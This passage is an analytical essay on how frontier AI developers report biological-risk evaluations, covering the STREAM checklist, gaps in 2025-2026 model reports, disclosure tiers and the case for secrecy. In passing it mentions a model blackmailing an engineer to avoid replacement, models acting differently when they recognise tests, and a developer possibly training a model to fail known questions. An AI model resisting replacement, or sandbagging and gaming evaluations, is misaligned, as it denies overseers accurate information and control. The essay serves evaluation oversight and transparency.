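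This secrecy keeps the scores meaningful and keeps a collection of expert answers on dual-use virology out of general circulation. But researchers outside the arrangement cannot examine the answer key, although models and experts are known to disagree about parts of it, and they cannot look for shortcuts that SecureBio missed. The method used by Ellison and colleagues requires results for each question, so outsiders who have only the overall score could not use it to find out which VCT questions still distinguish between models.

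Outsiders also depend on a small circle of people. Lennart Justen, who compared 27 models in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, also co-authored the paper that introduced VCT, so his comparison was independent of the developers but not of the test. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the companies that SecureBio assesses, supported the creation of the benchmark. None of this suggests that the scores are wrong, and it would be odd to rig a test so that the members' own products look dangerous. But a reader who doubts a result on SecureBio's public dashboard cannot re-grade the answers.

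## What detailed model reports leave out, and what outsiders cannot do as a result

SecureBio published enough about VCT for outsiders to notice when a developer had changed its format. Many other tests have no public description, so readers depend on what the developer chooses to write about them, which may not be much even in a long report. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, counted 122 pages in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, 36 of them on frontier risks. Readers still could not tell what scale Anthropic had used to score one of its main biological studies.

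### A checklist for model reports

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a list of 28 criteria for describing a chemical or biological benchmark. Developers can use it to decide what to include, and outsiders can use it to see what is missing. Its drafters included staff of SecureBio, METR, Stanford University and GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier developers. They took older reporting rules as precedents, including the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials. Another precedent was the practice among many social scientists of registering their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, which makes it harder to change them quietly afterwards.

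A reviewer gives full, partial or no credit on each criterion. Partial credit requires meeting a written minimum, and full credit requires a longer list of details. A developer that withholds sensitive details can still earn credit if an independent body vouches for those details.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which results would rule the ability in or out, and an example question with a response |
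| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, where the marking scheme came from, and how reliable the human or software graders were |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, and how the evaluators drew out the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
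| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts for later models, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

No benchmark has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply if people grade the answers and another three if software does. Three more apply if there is a human baseline, and two others if there isn't. A typical test therefore has to meet at most 23.

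STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself. A developer could earn full marks for a complete account of a useless test, and would do badly for describing an excellent benchmark in one paragraph. A high grade means only that outsiders have the information they need to judge the test.

### How three reports from 2025 measured up

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the three were among the most detailed available, so the results describe the industry's best reporting in spring 2025. All three companies finished their reports before STREAM existed, so a missing item does not mean that a company broke a rule.

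Two analysts independently graded most of the tests and wrote down their reasons. Only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent a summary to each company's safety team, invited objections, and considered the replies before finalising the grades. All three had also helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

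Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven. The figure of 16 makes the reports look more complete than they are, because it takes the best example of each criterion from anywhere in the three reports. Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA earned at least partial credit on 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and its long-form questions about biological risk on 8 of 22. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

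Developers could fix much of this with little effort. For their versions of VCT, for instance, Google DeepMind published confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic published the baseline but no intervals. Each company could have included what it left out. A developer can often find the number of questions or the experts' average score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and add it to the report in a sentence.

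The items that no company supplied are harder, and three of them matter most.

None of the reports included an example question. Anthropic, for instance, described a private benchmark of 33 questions that tested knowledge of biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or reason through a plan. Two questions about harmless yeast show the difference. "Which sugars does yeast ferment?" and "Here are six days of readings from a failing culture, so what should change?" both test knowledge of fermentation, but only the second calls for the kind of advice a struggling beginner would need. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example with any sensitive words removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. One question would give a future model little to memorise.

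The reports also lacked a full account of elicitation, including the prompts, tools and number of attempts used. Results from other fields suggest that its effect can be large. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. A Google DeepMind model's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed it several attempts instead of one. Without details of the elicitation, readers can't tell whether a biological score is near the model's limit or far below it. A developer that fears that publishing these details would help attackers or competitors could have an outside body vouch for its elicitation instead.

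Finally, no company explained which results would have led it to place its model at a different level of risk. OpenAI uses what it calls "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but neither explained how it would reach a decision if some scores were high and others low. Reed and colleagues recognise that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, because the tests are immature. They propose that developers publish in advance a set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, and remain free to revise it. The list would not be binding, but a company that changed its mind after seeing the scores would have to do so publicly.

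### Google's scores with and without a human comparison

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. According to Fortune (2025), critics saw this as a breach of commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, the company said it would publish one detailed technical report for each model family, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The report that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on 27 June, three months after the launch.

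Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological benchmarks and compared them only with results from other Gemini models. Readers could see that it did somewhat better than its predecessors on every test, but they could not tell from that alone whether it had gone from harmless to slightly less harmless or from expert to better than expert.

Reed and colleagues redrew the chart to include human expert scores from published papers on the benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. A score clearly below that of experts is a natural reason to rule out a dangerous ability, but the model did not score clearly below them on any of the tests.

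For the virology test, the new chart compares the model's score in the easier format with the experts' score in the harder one, a flaw its authors point out. The conclusion still holds because the model also beat the experts when SecureBio tested it in the harder format.

Google DeepMind had concluded that the model did not yet help consistently or completely with the key bottlenecks. That may well have been right, but the company did not publish the argument that could have supported it, which is that its tests were too easy to show danger. So readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

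### The threshold in Anthropic's acquisition trial

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, so Reed and colleagues did not grade uplift studies. The most instructive uplift study from 2025 is Anthropic's text-based trial, which tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

Anthropic compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet, and defined "total uplift" as the first group's score divided by the second's. It treated a total uplift of five as a sign of significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25%, so, as Ho and Berg noticed, the group with the model would have had to score 125% (5 × 25%) to reach that threshold.

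If 100% was the highest possible score, no model could have crossed the threshold, because even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 100 ÷ 25 = 4. Anthropic did not publish the range of the scale or the marking scheme, so readers cannot tell whether scores above 100% were possible.

Anthropic also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but this doesn't resolve the question. If *u* is the score with the model and *c* the score without it, Ho and Berg think the company probably calculated raw uplift as (*u* − *c*)/*u*. This matches a fivefold increase, which gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The more obvious definition, *u* − *c*, would put the required score at 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05, or 105%, still above 100%.

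One possible innocent explanation is that graders could award extra marks for a plan that was better than a reference answer. Another is that Anthropic may have chosen the multiple before it knew how the internet group would do. If that group had scored 10%, a fivefold uplift would have required only 50%. A general weakness of thresholds expressed as ratios is that they become harder to reach as the control group does better. Anthropic could have stated the maximum score in one line, and it is hard to see how that would have helped an attacker.

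The press also had trouble interpreting the result. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* put the uplift at 2.5 times, which corresponds to a score of about 63%, and described this as just below the threshold for stricter safeguards. But 2.5 is only half the cut-off of five, so either the description is wrong or Anthropic was also using a lower cut-off.

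Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. These safeguards belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its standard for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific background obtain or use such weapons. The company called the step precautionary because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk as it had for every earlier model. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was dangerous, but that it was close enough that they preferred to be cautious.

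This is consistent with a result below the threshold. An uplift of five would have been evidence that the model was dangerous, whereas ASL-3 applied if Anthropic simply could not show that it wasn't. Ho and Berg considered the decision largely justified. But the one threshold readers could examine did not settle the matter, and they could not tell which results did. Kaplan also told TIME that Anthropic might relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. The company did not specify what results would justify this, and since its policy is voluntary, it also judges its own compliance.

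In fairness to Anthropic, Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear risk thresholds for their individual tests, so nobody could check their reports for impossible thresholds.

### Conclusions that the scores do not explain

A missing explanation matters more when a company decides that a model does not need stronger safeguards. In the o3 report, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI presented four biological tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI considered it nearly saturated, and matched or beat the expert baseline on the other three. These results look more like evidence for a dangerous ability than against it. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the model was still below the High threshold, but it did not publish them.

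Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, but under less restrictive safeguards. It reported that Sonnet remained below the thresholds of concern and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Opus. The comparison with Opus is weak evidence that Sonnet is safe, because if a score of 40% on some test were enough to help a novice, a model scoring 50% would be unsafe even if another model scored 60%. Anthropic also mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which ones it had based its decision on.

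Anthropic also changed its treatment of LAB-Bench without explanation. In its Claude Sonnet 3.7 report, Anthropic described its LAB-Bench evaluation as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a dangerous ability. In the later Claude 4 report, it noted that the models scored below the LAB-Bench threshold and did not mention its earlier view.

Ho and Berg concluded that outsiders could do little more than trust the developers' claims, even for the companies that had shared the most. They add that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since finding a dangerous ability brings extra work and restrictions. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from other industries, including one in which the drug company Merck concealed worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for about five years. Nothing in the 2025 reports suggests deception of that kind, and Anthropic's decision on Opus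 4 went against its commercial interest. But readers who see only a company's conclusion can't tell whether the company reached it honestly or because it was convenient.

### The same gaps in autumn 2026

OpenAI now describes some of its tests concretely enough for readers to see their limits. Turner reproduces the GPT-6.2 report's account of the simulated laboratory project. The model received no further guidance once a run had started, and the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. A good result would therefore be better evidence of what the model could do for a professional laboratory than for an amateur working alone. OpenAI also disclosed that the two pandemic experts searched for dangerous ideas with minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge and is only starting to look. Readers can therefore judge how far to trust the finding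 that the model was weak at the task, since experts who pushed it harder might have got more out of it.

OpenAI has made less progress on explaining which results would change its assessment. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for the High threshold and slightly better overall on those for Critical. SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Sequitur Research found large improvements in the simulated laboratory. These were the largest gains, but OpenAI had not yet set a threshold for that evaluation. OpenAI says it has begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology, but readers still do not know how large an improvement, on which tests, would meet that threshold.

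Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar gap. Anthropic openly reports that the teams of scientists in its exercise ran into significant operational problems, which it partly attributes to the software around the model, and that the model overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were. Both details help readers interpret the scores, and the first suggests that better tools might have produced higher ones. But thezvi, who agrees that the model does not belong at CB-2, complains that Anthropic never made clear what higher score would have put it there. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 would have been enough.

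Anthropic still relies on comparison for its less capable models. In its May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model, and in June it used the same reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5. This is a sensible way to save effort, and it matches the order of testing that the Frontier Model Forum describes. But the case for the weaker model then depends on the report on the stronger one. If Anthropic did not explain there why the stronger model was acceptable, readers cannot learn the reason from the comparison.

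Google has divided its reporting between documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is separate from the model card and applies a framework that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's known limitations and Google's approach to evaluating content safety. Readers who want all the published information on one model may have to gather it from several documents, some about an earlier model. Both publications predate Gemini 4, so they do not show what Google has disclosed about its newest models.

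Another gap has opened since McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM. Models increasingly seem to recognise when they are being tested, and a model that does might behave differently in ordinary use. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra discusses the same limitation for its alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi suspects this explains its flat biology results.

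That is only a guess, because the tests measure different skills and small declines can happen by chance. To check it, outsiders would need to know how often the model mentioned being tested during the biological evaluations and whether it scored lower when it did. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers this information.

### What missing detail prevents

The most direct loss is replication, because an outsider repeating a test needs the questions, the marking scheme, the elicitation details and the same model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not be enough, because developers often test private versions of their models with private software. The model version alone can cause confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* had to distinguish models by month of release because the company had issued new ones while the July versions remained in use in some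 products. OpenAI also disclosed that it runs safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content, at the models' lowest reasoning settings, so an outsider who used a higher setting could get a different result even if nobody had made a mistake.

A report can state such conditions briefly, as outside evaluators have shown. At the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio said that OpenAI had switched off its filters for biological content and that the main scores came from a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to launch.

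Models are also harder to compare, especially when their refusal rates differ. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests, but scored higher than a newer OpenAI model on the questions they answered. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers eight of the other ten correctly. Its score is 8% if refusals count as errors and 80% if they don't. A second model that refuses nothing and gets 60 right scores 60% either way. The first model therefore looks far worse or clearly better depending on how refusals are scored, which a developer might not report. Even if the developer reports the refusal rate, the comparison is uncertain, because the ten questions the first model answered may have been the easy ones.

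Ho and Berg also noted that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's private acquisition trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable. A developer that used a weaker test could miss a dangerous ability that another developer would have caught.

Missing detail also prevents researchers from pooling results, which matters most for uplift studies because they are small. Suppose two groups run the yeast-planning study described earlier and mark the plans out of 100. One finds that the model adds 10 points, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty due to chance) of 5. The other finds a gain of 20 points, with a standard error of 10. The usual method weights each result by one over its standard error squared, here 0.04 and 0.01. The combined gain is (0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 20) ÷ 0.05 = 12 points, with a standard error of about 4.5. Each group's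 gain was twice its standard error, but the combined gain is about 2.7 times its standard error, so the pooled evidence is stronger than either group's alone.

Outside researchers cannot combine a developer's result with those of other studies if the developer reports only that its model multiplied scores by 2.5. That figure could describe a rise from 4% to 10%, which might leave almost everyone failing, or from 25% to about 63%. Without a standard error, researchers also cannot decide how much weight to give the result. Even with the actual scores and a standard error, they would need to know that the tasks and participants were similar enough across studies for an average to be meaningful.

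Missing detail also leaves errors uncorrected for longer. Developers often prepare these reports under commercial deadlines, so mistakes are likely. When Anthropic described VCT as saturated, Ho and Berg could challenge the claim because SecureBio had published the test's design and other models' scores. In the acquisition trial, a required score of 125% looked wrong to them, but without the scoring scale they could not tell whether the threshold, the baseline or their own reading was at fault.

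Disclosing even small details allows them to be corrected. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 report, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one passage. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. Anyone who had repeated that test with the original limit would have given the model a smaller token budget than Anthropic did, and might have attributed a lower score to the model rather than to the limit.

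## Why developers withhold results, and how far the reasons hold

Developers give some reasons for leaving details out of their biological results, and critics suspect others. The Frontier Model Forum set out the industry's position in a guide issued on 18 March 2025. The guide draws on the Forum's expert discussions and reflects member companies' preliminary thinking about which evaluation information to share. All three developers whose reports Reed and colleagues graded belong to the Forum, and they published those reports in the few months after the guide. The guide therefore helps to show which gaps in the reports the industry would defend.

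### The Forum's three tiers

The Forum sorts information from an evaluation by who should see it. An asterisk marks information whose tier may change with the result.

| Tier | Who sees it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public disclosure | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; models tested\*; task examples\*; analysis methodology\*; key high-level findings\*; study limitations |
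| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; high-level model enhancements\* |
| 3. Private disclosure | The developer and others who need the information to reduce the risk, such as a national security agency | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

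A threat model describes who might attack, by what means and with what help. "Model enhancements" is the Forum's term for elicitation techniques.

The tiers restrict information by default, and it moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. A developer would normally name the models it tested, for example, but the Frontier Model Forum advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk.

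Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but not enough agreed to put these in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that a developer could publish how many hours it spent on elicitation, or general principles such as whether the model had tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. That distinction is hard to apply, because a prompt that gets the best performance in a test may do the same for an attacker.

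The guide recommends more disclosure than the later reports provided. It advises publishing one example question with any hazardous words removed, the human baseline, and enough of the analysis for readers to assess the numbers critically. None of the three reports contained an example question, and Google DeepMind gave no human baselines. Anthropic could cite the guide for keeping the marking scheme of its acquisition trial private, since the Forum reserves detailed uplift methods for the narrower tiers. Withholding the range of possible scores is harder to defend on that basis, because readers need the range to interpret a published score. The Forum's recommendations are voluntary and preliminary, so no company broke a rule by publishing less.

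### Less detail about more dangerous models

Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted more transparency in every category when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. Readers could therefore learn much less about a dangerous model than about a harmless one.

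Developers can reasonably defend publishing more about their tests when they claim an ability is absent than when they admit it is present. If a claim of absence is wrong, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs, so the claim deserves close checking. A developer that admits the ability is present has already accepted the conclusion that requires stronger safeguards, and the details of its tests are more useful to an attacker. But readers also need to know whether those safeguards are strong enough, how far the model is past the threshold, and how soon open-weight models might catch up, and they can't learn any of this from a risk level of "High".

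When developers decide what to publish after seeing the result, missing details also become evidence that a model is dangerous, and attackers can draw that inference as easily as scientists can. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and developers withhold the details for 18 of those 20 and for 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Of the 42 models with missing details, 18 are dangerous, or 43%, compared with 20% of all models.

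A developer could avoid most of this problem by choosing the tier before running the test. This would also stop it from picking whichever tier suited it once it knew the score. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends early decisions for biology in general, because a late attempt at secrecy can draw attention to what it is meant to hide. In 2011, for example, a US advisory board recommended against publishing two influenza papers, but one of the scientists had already presented his work at a conference. Developers would still need an exception for surprises, such as a test that reveals a specific new threat.

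### Information and attention hazards

The reason developers give most openly is that details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues, who want fuller reports, accept this. So does an international network of government evaluators, whose advice Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The network aims to maximise transparency by default, but it would withhold hazardous datasets, techniques for getting past safeguards, and test questions that later models might train on.

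The strongest case for secrecy depends on who the attackers are likely to be. As Lewis and colleagues point out, a few highly skilled adversaries would probably discover an easy insight themselves, so publishing it gives them little. Among a large number of unskilled adversaries, most may never find it alone. Capability thresholds are largely about this unskilled group. A biological evaluation is a systematic search for the points where a model would help them most, so they could learn from a complete account which model to use and what to ask it. Developers can also release a withheld detail later but can't take back a published one. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it.

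They also give two historical examples of attention hazards. Japan developed biological weapons before and during the Second World War partly because it took an international ban as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful. Al-Qaeda began its own programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism. In both cases the harm came from public attention to a general idea, not from technical details.

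That makes the examples weaker support for secrecy today, because the general idea is no longer secret. Developers announce that their models have crossed biological thresholds. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for biology that could aid weapons development. Leaving a human baseline out of a model report does not hide the possibility of misuse, which the companies themselves publicise. Attention hazards are still a good reason to conceal specifics, such as which dangerous subject a model is unusually helpful on.

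The companies' public statements are also in tension with a broad claim that publishing results is hazardous. Biosecurity experts told the New York Times in 2026 that several chatbots had given them detailed advice about turning pathogens into weapons. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. If that is right, a heavily redacted example should be safe to publish. The companies could reply that gathering scattered public facts in one answer may be dangerous, but that would weaken their reassurance that the information was public.

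Secrecy can also keep a mistaken belief about danger from being corrected. In 2013 scientists withheld the genetic sequence of what they thought was a new toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. This severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the original claims. A developer's private finding could likewise overstate or understate a model's danger, and outsiders would lack the material to check it.

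Ho and Berg accept that hazards explain some of the missing detail, but call them "unlikely to be the full story". Their examples of harmless omissions are the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial, whether elicitation was sufficient, and who did the red teaming. An outsider needs all three to judge a result, and none of them describes how to do anything dangerous.

### Flaws that attackers could exploit

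The case for secrecy is clearest when someone finds a specific way around a model's safeguards. The Forum would share the details only with those who can act on them, then more widely once the developer has fixed the flaw or after a set period, such as 12 months. The government network similarly warns that a full public account of safeguard tests would be a step-by-step guide to misusing the model.

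This kind of secrecy need not last long. SecureBio gave OpenAI its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, including the weak refusals, on 30 October 2026. OpenAI corrected the problem, and SecureBio then published an account of it on 2 December. The delay was 33 days, less than a tenth as long as in the Forum's example. A developer can also discuss flaws publicly without explaining how to use them. Anthropic's Risk Report has a section on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. It covers how available highly effective ones are and how Anthropic deals with them.

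Deciding when a flaw is fixed is difficult. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one of the chatbots, said the company later added safeguards that he thought were insufficient. If the developer alone decides, it can publish too early or use an unfinished repair as an excuse not to publish. Developers of open-weight models may never meet the Forum's first condition, since they can't repair downloaded copies.

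Even while a flaw remains, a developer can report how the model scored on a troubleshooting test with its safeguards off, without disclosing how to remove them from the public version.

### Private tests and leaked questions

The Forum also treats some tests as proprietary, putting bespoke benchmarks in the second tier and private datasets in the third. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework in which the developer aims to share evaluation results with governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". The assessment found no commitment to share evaluation reports with the public.

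A company that pays experts to write a test may reasonably want to keep the questions from its rivals, but it can describe the test without publishing the questions. OpenAI disclosed how many unpublished results it had used in Bio-Probe and where they came from. Meta gave almost no detail about its tests of Llama 4, but its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists private evaluations of high-risk capabilities beside public ones. Meta explains there that the private evaluations cover work that maps directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them.

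Contamination is a better reason to keep questions private. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found contamination inflates scores more in larger models. In a test of dangerous abilities, an inflated score would at least err on the side of caution. A greater worry is that a developer could train a model to fail or refuse the known questions without removing the related knowledge, and then report a reassuring score.

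Neither danger requires a developer to hide everything. Publishing one question from Anthropic's private set of 33 could raise a later model's score by at most three percentage points, even if the model memorised the answer. Publishing the number of questions, the scoring rule or the experts' average would reveal no answers.

Some developers and evaluators may avoid outside testing because the developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights and the evaluator doesn't want to send its questions to the developer's computers. Trask and colleagues tried to solve this with a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The two sides first check a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software, which would reveal any alteration. The developer then uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. The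 enclave runs only code that both have approved, sends the overall scores to the evaluator, and shuts down.

In their pilot, they ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons. The technology adds less than 5% to the computing cost. The pilot was a small first step, since it used a lightweight model and didn't test dangerous biology. Users must also trust the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not to collude, and in this case Google both owned the model and ran the cloud. But if the method works for flagship models, developers will find it harder to argue that confidentiality rules out independent tests, though they would still have to agree to publish the scores.

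### Cost, expertise and release schedules

Good biological tests are expensive. McCaslin and colleagues note that grading by human experts takes time and money. Ho and Berg were not surprised that the tests they reviewed in 2025 included no wet-lab trials. They suggest running these trials about every six months if running one for each release costs too much. A shortage of experts may also limit disclosure, because someone who understands biological threats has to check each report for hazards before it is published.

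These costs are a better explanation for not running a test than for running one and barely describing it. By the time a developer writes the report, it has already paid for the questions, the graders and the computing. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their checklist and found that a few sentences were enough for many items.

Lack of time more plausibly explains the thin descriptions. McCaslin and colleagues note that several internal teams and outside evaluators often contribute to one report under intense time pressure. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before the model's public release. An author in a hurry could easily leave out a confidence interval if nobody had asked for one.

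But a deadline explains only what is missing on release day. Anthropic corrected its report on Claude Opus 4.8 within a week, so a developer can add a missing baseline after release. If an item is still missing months later, the developer has either chosen to leave it out or not thought it important enough to add.

### Legal exposure

Commentators have raised the legal risks of disclosure more than developers have. The legal writer Andrea Martinez points out that developers often license other companies' proprietary material to build and evaluate their models, usually under non-disclosure agreements. A developer that publishes too much about a licensed test could face a claim for breach of contract.

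California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers redact their public disclosures where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An article in Lawfare had criticised draft bills that let companies make trade-secret redactions with no process to verify or contest them. Under the final law, readers at least learn that something is missing, and an unredacted copy exists if a dispute arises.

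The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could encourage companies to say less, since a shorter report contains fewer statements that might turn out to be wrong. But the legal risk is modest. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for developers subject to the stricter reporting rules, which apply to those with revenue of at least $500 million a year.

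Legal caution can explain why a developer redacts a passage about a licensed test, but it is a poor explanation for omitting the score range from the developer's own study or a human baseline that is already published.

### The commercial cost of a dangerous finding

Critics such as Ho and Berg infer this last reason from the extra work and restrictions that a dangerous finding brings. Publicity about risks may also prompt restrictions. An anonymous biologist argues in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that Anthropic's warnings about AI helped bring about a US government order that led the company to take down Claude Fable 5, and that similar warnings about biology could lead to harsh restrictions on research. The essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive calling for regulation, but doesn't show that his words caused the order, and the dispute it describes was about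 cybersecurity. It is better evidence that people fear restrictions prompted by publicity than that companies have faced them.

The leading developers have published some of their worst news, including the biological thresholds that their models have crossed, which suggests that commercial cost is not the main reason they withhold results. Anthropic also disclosed a lapse that outsiders would have struggled to discover. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access.

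The incentive fits some other gaps better. It is strongest when a developer decides that a model close to a threshold falls below it, and OpenAI's explanation for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4 were thinnest on that decision. Google DeepMind left out human scores that would have shown Gemini 2.5 Pro beating experts on three tests. But a lack of time or of an agreed reporting format could have produced the same omissions. The incentive also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic left the confidence intervals out of their VCT results when they had published the more alarming comparison with experts.

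Anthropic (2026) has asked governments to require developers of the most capable models to engage external evaluators and disclose results. This request is consistent with a real commercial disadvantage to disclosing results when competitors don't, because a rule that binds every company would remove that disadvantage. It is hard to explain as a simple wish to hide bad news.

### Having a third party vouch for the details

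McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation, in which an independent party vouches for details that really are too sensitive to publish. For example, a government institute could confirm that it had read the prompts used for elicitation and thought the effort adequate. Readers would then know whether to trust a low score without seeing the prompts.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an outside reviewer can examine material withheld from the public, although these examples concern sabotage and automated research, not biology. For the first report, METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, and both the report and the review changed as a result. METR (2026) also saw the unredacted version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in its review.

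A reviewer with this access can disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. Someone who had read only the public text could not easily have made that criticism with confidence, because the missing passages might have contained the needed evidence. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report.

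Attestation still depends on the developer's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. METR removed some details from a public report after OpenAI had reviewed it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, says the redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. That may well be true, but readers again have to take an insider's word for it. The government network advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which would help readers judge how far to trust such assurances.

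An attestation that an experiment was done well also can't replace the missing data, which other scientists need to repeat the experiment or combine its results with their own. An attestation makes sense for a dangerous prompt or a detailed threat model, but a company could publish a score range itself instead of asking an outsider to vouch for it.

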